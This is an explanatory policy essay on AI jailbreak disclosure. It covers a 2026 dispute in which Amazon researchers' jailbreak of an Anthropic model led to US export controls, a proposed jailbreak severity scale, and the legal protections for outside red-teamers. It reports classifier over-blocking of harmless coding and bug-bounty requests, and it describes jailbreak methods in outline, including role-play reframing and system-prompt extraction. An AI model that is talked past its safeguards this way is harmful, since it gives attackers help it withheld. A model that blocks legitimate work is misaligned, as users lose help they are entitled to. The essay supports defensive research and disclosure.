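Amazon's finding was probably not the only reason for the order. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If that suspicion was the main concern, a better filter on Fable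 5 would have done little to address it, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

### Anthropic's case and an outside review

Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify the order. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release new models.

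Anthropic later supported this with tests it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including one each from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit.

Anthropic had also privately asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties and founded Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta, she explains that the researchers had used Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, not on anyone's network. Moussouris thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need it to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She had spent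 years renegotiating the Wassenaar export rules and thought this restriction repeated their mistake by hampering defenders without stopping attackers.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Her argument is strong, but it also applies to attackers. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so someone with a copy of another person's code could ask for repairs and learn where to attack. The added risk depends on whether Fable 5 would find flaws that other tools miss, and it apparently did not in Amazon's tests.

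Officials could have made a better argument than the ones they gave in public. Someone who can get a model to do one forbidden task may be able to get it to do others, and Amazon's researchers had needed two days at most. Nobody could know on 12 June what else the technique could make the model do. That uncertainty justified urgent testing much more than it justified a 90-minute deadline, especially if attackers could get the same results from a model that stayed online. The government says it ran its own tests.

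### What the repair cost

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency found its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

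The main fix was a new classifier to filter out dangerous content. Anthropic reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

Even a small rise in false alarms could affect many people. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers send a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks using this technique. A classifier that catches 99% stops 99 attacks. If it also wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the other requests, it interrupts honest work about 5,000 times a day. Attacks are normally rare compared with ordinary use, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make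 the model less useful to defenders. Sending blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 reduces that loss.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that getting past them doesn't immediately give someone dangerous help. It calls this policy a safety margin. Anthropic thinks Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers without getting close to anything dangerous. An outsider can see that they got past, but has to rely on the company, or on access to its tests, to know where the danger begins.

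The margin also affects people who look for flaws in other software. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block bug bounty work, among other activities, until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users. An amateur who wants to report a flaw to a software company may therefore get less help from the model than a professional at one of Anthropic's partners.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Anthropic began drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale would rate jailbreaks that help with hacking.

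It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give attackers the same help. | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many targets or kinds of attack. |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts. | It works on the first or second try. |
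| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person is keeping it confidential. | It is already public. |

A jailbreak's total score places it at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. For any other jailbreak, reviewers can raise the level given by the total, for example when no repair is likely soon or when an attacker could combine several jailbreaks, but they cannot lower it.

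Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021, the month the flaw became public, and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would count as severe on the scale. Getting a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing.

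This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it can underrate a weakness that several models share. Suppose people can get five companies' models to write the same malicious program. Each company can point to the other four and argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing. All five ratings could then be zero, even though attackers would be worse off if all five companies fixed the problem. Comparing each model only with tools that nobody can withdraw, such as models people have already downloaded, would avoid some of this.

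The discoverability axis could also cause conflict with the people who find flaws, because a technique scores higher if it is published and lower if it is kept confidential. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but it lets a company blame part of a flaw's severity on the person who made it public. Microsoft's Scott Culp made much the same complaint about published exploits in 2001.

### Who should do the grading

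If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The government considered the same finding serious enough to stop everyone from using the model. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific questions to argue about, such as whether a weaker model could do the same work, but it would not have settled which side was right.

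Resilient Cyber argues that companies should not own the scale that rates their own models, just as software vendors would not be credible if they ran their own scoring system. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are. Outside testers also want their findings to look important, so these disputes do not prove that the companies are wrong. But the companies decide what to do about a flaw, and they pay for any shutdown or repair.

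One alternative is to move the work to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. It is already developing a scoring system that covers jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Resilient Cyber favours the move, although its writer has a stake in the scoring project as a founding member. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, alongside people from government agencies and universities, so the companies would have less control but still considerable influence.

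CNAS would give the government a larger role. It recommends that officials collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with developers. This system would be more independent of the companies. But in June 2026 the government acted without publishing its evidence, and a prober might hesitate to report a small flaw if officials could respond by shutting down a product. Published criteria and a right of reply would make the proposal much more attractive.

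Experience with software suggests that a severity score alone should not determine how urgently a flaw is fixed. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS scores do not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It adds that the US government no longer uses the scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies. The CJS scale has a similar gap. It rates the jailbreak technique, but the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in one that only answers questions about deliveries.

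In late November 2026 Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft and asking for comments.

### Who hears about a flaw, and when

Software companies spent about twenty years working out where outsiders should report flaws. AI companies could have reused the same channels, but often excluded jailbreaks from them. When OpenAI opened its first public bug bounty in April 2023, it accepted reports of ordinary security holes but not reports about what users could get a model to say. The exclusion was understandable, because bounties are designed for separate bugs that somebody can fix one by one. But it left people who found a serious jailbreak without an obvious place to report it.

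Developers have since opened special programmes, including Anthropic's on HackerOne for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt does not qualify. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will therefore probably learn of any significant jailbreak that a prober reports to Anthropic.

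Bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks often come with confidentiality terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT's agent past its safeguards on biological and chemical hazards, and participants had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret. Secrecy is easy to defend when the answers might help someone make a weapon, but Gleave complains that complicated agreements also suppress disclosure more generally. A Project Zero deadline lets a finder publish if the vendor does nothing, whereas an agreement with no end date lets the company decide the timing. An agreement could instead keep dangerous answers secret permanently but let the finder announce after 60 or 90 days that the jailbreak existed and whether the company had fixed it.

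Pliny the Liberator, who had publicised the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, decided in July 2026 to withhold a finding. Withholding a technique can be responsible when publication would mostly help attackers. But it prevents other people from checking the finding or telling whether a later model still has the same weakness, so it matters a lot whether the developer or another trusted party gets the details.

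Independent evaluators are developing a middle course. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires them to follow the disclosure rules they publish. This fills a gap, because ISO's software standards mostly set duties for vendors rather than for the people who find flaws. It also lets developers know in advance what an evaluator will do with unfavorable findings.

Transluce normally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, but not always of behavioural flaws. It classes most weaknesses in a model's safeguards as behavioural flaws and only the most severe, such as universal jailbreaks or those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as security vulnerabilities. The distinction is sensible but not always clear, because a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists, and a fix may be found later. If Moussouris was right about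 Amazon's finding, it would not have counted as a security vulnerability in June, but three weeks later Anthropic had a filter that stopped it nearly every time.

Transluce may also withhold some of its test prompts from the developer, which would make little sense for an ordinary software bug. Suppose it finds 100 prompts that produce the same bad behaviour and gives the developer 60. If the developer's repair stops the behaviour on all 60 but on only ten of the other 40, the developer has mostly taught the model to recognise the examples. If the repair also works on nearly all of the other 40, it has probably fixed the underlying behaviour.

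Transluce may also warn other companies when a flaw might affect their models. It may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for models that people have downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies. It may give no advance notice to a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour.

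## What legal protection do independent AI model probers have?

An AI developer that objects to a prober's work rarely needs a lawyer, because it can close the prober's account. Users accept a contract, the terms of service, when they sign up, and it usually lets the company end the service if it thinks a user has broken the terms, without first proving it in court. AT&T usually had to collect evidence and persuade a prosecutor before it could stop a phreak.

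Most AI companies' terms of service restrict probing. Google's May 2024 terms forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection outside the company's own testing programmes. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids bypassing a model's safeguards to produce harmful output without the company's permission. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures.

Developers have separate rules for people who report security holes. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's rules, which limit testers to steps "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists" and require them to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports testers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

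### Closed accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had good reasons for the suspensions.

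They do describe the case of Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors and a film artist who showed that Midjourney could reproduce movie frames. After Midjourney banned him, he opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if a user knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The company had reason to worry about lawsuits, but Southen was documenting the infringement rather than selling the pictures.

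In September 2024 OpenAI warned people who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla. OpenAI had said it wanted to keep the reasoning unaltered so that it could monitor the model, and to protect a competitive advantage. The first reason concerns safety, but any company could give the second for keeping outsiders away.

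The threat of a ban can also change what people study. A team testing jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. Longpre and colleagues say some researchers pick milder tests than they otherwise would, or share their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who want better protection, and it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

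Probers can avoid the risk by running a downloaded model on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models for this reason. But testing a downloaded model reveals little about the filters and monitoring around the hosted models that most people use.

### One evening with a chatbot

Suppose a hobbyist in the United States pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and it refuses to explain how to pick the lock on a medicine cabinet. She rewrites her request as a scene from a play, gets the explanation, and posts her prompts and the answer on her blog.

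She has probably broken her contract, and the company can close her account immediately. It could also sue her, but damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and the company would struggle to show that one blog post had lost it a measurable amount of money. Losing the account may hurt her far more than a lawsuit would benefit the company, especially if she also needs the account for work.

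The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, has been a smaller risk since the Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren (2021). A hobbyist who uses her own account and the same text box as every other customer has a good argument that her access was authorized. However, the court did not decide whether a contract can make access unauthorized, so the AI company could argue that its terms barred her. To sue under the Act, the company would usually also have to show at least $5,000 in losses.

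Companies sometimes describe prompting as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and described the way the newspaper had prompted its models to obtain examples as hacking. It did not sue the Times for hacking.

The hobbyist would take a greater risk if the developer banned her and she returned with a new account, as Southen did. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Power Ventures, a company that accessed Facebook through its users' accounts, had broken the Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The ruling predates Van Buren and concerned a business, but a developer could still cite it against her.

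Independent AI model probers can't be sure that the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers covers them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy is about security flaws, and a chatbot that explains lock-picking or rates job applicants differently by race may not have a security flaw. Prosecution over a blog post about such behavior is very unlikely, but the department has not ruled it out.

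### The copyright petition

Hobbyists have least to fear from copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls, because of a decision that formally went against researchers. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption for people who study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, then asked for the exemption to also cover other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of the research in letters.

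The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs were among the opponents, because they feared that the exemption would extend to disc players containing AI. The Copyright Office narrowed the proposal to hosted AI systems, which removed most of that worry, but still recommended refusing it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports the final decision to deny the exemption, issued that October.

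The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that the usual methods of testing a chatbot probably don't break the law in the first place. Under the law, an access control is something that requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in. A password fits this definition, so breaking through a login could be illegal. The Office considered three other obstacles:

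- **Account bans.** Someone who opens a new account gives the login system a valid password and does not bypass it. This may break the company's terms, but most district courts that have considered the question would not call it circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** A limit on how many requests a user can send in a minute only makes the user wait.
- **Safeguards.** A chatbot's filters and training don't require a key. An almost endless variety of prompts gets through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

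The Office also found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem, because companies could still close their accounts. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions. Nobody had given an example of a project that researchers dropped because of the copyright law. The Office added that an exemption might do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

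The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office, agreed with it about new accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that tricking a model into revealing its system prompt would bypass an access control. On that view, Kevin Liu may have bypassed one in 2023 when he got Bing's chatbot to reveal its instructions. The Office's view is more convincing, since Liu typed ordinary sentences into a text box that Microsoft provided, but courts are not bound by the Office's view.

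The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can now cite the Copyright Office's decision if a company threatens them under copyright law. They may still be liable under other hacking laws, or if they break encryption for a purpose other than security. The Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification, which gives the Center some reason to present the outcome as a success, but the article's description seems fair.

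The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The overview does not list the classes' subjects, so it is unclear whether any covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and the new exemptions will run from October 2027. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as an example of a researcher who dropped a particular project on a lawyer's advice.

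### Other people's data and dangerous answers

The legal risk rises sharply if the hobbyist reaches other customers' data. Suppose she changes a number in the chatbot's web address and sees a stranger's conversation about a medical problem. Like the bank customer who changed 1041 to 1042, she might not have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the company would have a much better argument than it had over the lock-picking. If she then collects a thousand conversations as proof, she will struggle to claim she was avoiding harm.

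Yet she may have more protection here than in the lock-picking case, provided she stops at once and reports the flaw. The Justice Department's policy and most companies' safe harbours cover ordinary security holes like the one she found. In early 2024 those safe harbours typically excluded jailbreaks and harmful output, so a tester could have a promise of protection for accidentally seeing a stranger's messages but none for getting a chatbot to write an insult. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

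American law gives the hobbyist wide freedom to publish dangerous answers from a model. Even the federal ban on spreading instructions for explosives applies only if she intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that the person she is teaching intends to use them for one. But publishing a detailed recipe for a weapon would give the AI company a strong reason to ban her, and would weaken any claim that she was acting in good faith.

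In many countries, it is a crime to get an image generator to produce sexual pictures of children, whatever the purpose, and a developer cannot promise testers immunity from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, to protect testers. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let approved organisations check whether models can produce such images.

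### Two promises from developers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the hacking law and waive the terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts. It would also have to offer an appeal and restore any account it closed by mistake.

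In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service or destroying data, and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy.

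A lock-picking hobbyist could qualify for the promised legal protection without a degree or an employer, because it depends on how people behave. She would have to report a jailbreak before blogging about it, and the company could not be the only judge of whether she acted in good faith.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but the wording did not make clear which activities it covered or whether an amateur's work would count as academic. Other companies were slow to follow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged them.

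### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can adopt, on 20 January. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues over authorised work.

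The company can make these promises only for systems it owns or controls. If an airline adopts the framework for a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't promise that the developer of the model won't.

*Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its customers, says the tester and the company should try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and look to accepted practice if they can't. The company can't withdraw the protection afterwards. This is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but the guide doesn't name anyone to settle disputes. An exemption from the terms may also keep a tester's account open, but the listed commitments don't explicitly promise this, whereas Longpre and colleagues' technical safe harbour does.

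It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the framework. New programmes on HackerOne's platform get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but each must opt in to the AI version. Programmes that opt in display a badge. HackerOne's guide lists the British Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as examples of organisations that offer a safe harbour in general, not as adopters of the AI version. Neither the guide nor SiliconANGLE's launch report names a leading AI developer that has adopted the AI version. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment.

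### Telling researchers from criminals

Developers can reasonably object to all such promises because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. The developer sees only the request, and a request for a convincing phishing email looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a thief.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbour depends on the researcher's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to steal money would have broken the rules and get no protection. Judging conduct afterwards works well in lawsuits, because a judge has months to look at the evidence, but less well for account suspensions, since a developer that waits to see what a user does with dangerous information may be too late.

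Letting users appeal a ban solves much of the problem of telling researchers from people who misuse a model. Suppose a developer's filters flag 1,000 accounts a day for seeking help with weapons, and five belong to researchers. If the developer spares everyone who claims to be doing research, the other 995 can make the same claim. If it closes all 1,000 and reviews only those who appeal, a researcher can show a written plan and a report already sent to the company. The researcher loses a few days' access, but the developer doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions immediately. This only works if the developer answers appeals, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

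Publication is a harder problem, because a safe harbour could protect someone who spreads a dangerous method, and a 90-day delay before publication may not be long enough to stop a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues answer that strict disclosure rules can set extra conditions for the most dangerous findings. This is a good answer if the rules still let the finder announce that the jailbreak exists.

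Refusing all protection also burdens researchers more than criminals, who already break the terms of service and can open new accounts under false names. A researcher who publishes under her own name is easy to ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the related argument that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

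### Access for people the developer knows

Developers have generally preferred to choose their testers. OpenAI vets applicants to its network of outside experts. CyberScoop reports that the company commissions the tests, decides whom to ask, and may use some members for only five to ten hours a year. In February 2026 OpenAI began letting security professionals verify their identity to get more help from its models with hacking-related work. That programme is for people who use a model to test other software, and does not permit them to attack the model itself.

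Checking a prober's identity gives the developer a real person to hold responsible, though it does not reveal the person's intent. It also lets the developer grant access to dangerous abilities that it would not offer to a stranger. For tests involving biological weapons, verified access is probably better than a safe harbour for anyone with an account.

However, testers chosen by a developer are less independent. A developer can leave out its critics or stop inviting people who embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes, while people without contacts might get no reply. An identity check would also exclude probers who work anonymously, as Pliny the Liberator does and as Rain Forest Puppy did when he wrote his disclosure policy.

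Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations vet researchers. Each organisation would get its own access keys, choose who uses them and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already worked with the University of Michigan in this way to give researchers access to social media data. The arrangement would stop a developer from rejecting individual critics, though the developer could still pick friendly organisations. A hobbyist might struggle to find an organisation willing to vouch for her, since it would be taking a risk for someone it does not employ.

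### Laws that regulate the developers

New laws in 2025 and 2026 imposed duties on AI developers but did little to protect people who test their models without an invitation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the state's emergency services office, but the law does not stop a developer from closing their accounts.

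New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These reports may give outsiders more to examine, but the Act, like SB 53, contains no safe harbour for probers.

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten AI bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None made researchers liable for anything, but none contained a safe harbour for authorised security research done with the help of an AI model.

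The review is mainly about people who use AI as a tool. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to look for holes in its network, and he asks a chatbot to sort the results of a scan. The chatbot can't see his contract. If the law requires the chatbot's developer to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the developer has another reason to refuse his request. Disclose.io labels this an inference and acknowledges that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills also concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So the effect on ordinary testing is probably small so far.

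Connecticut's law avoids part of the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has granted. The hospital's tester has authorisation, so his work falls outside the definition, but the law does not stop a developer from treating his request as misuse. It also does not help the hobbyist, who has no permission to jailbreak the chatbot.

The strongest written protection is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the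 results.

The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. The code combines most of what Longpre and colleagues proposed in their legal and technical safe harbours, with a shorter wait before publication than they proposed.

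But the promise appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted. A university laboratory or a group such as Transluce could apply, and so could a hobbyist with a $20 account, but the company sets the criteria, which it has to publish.
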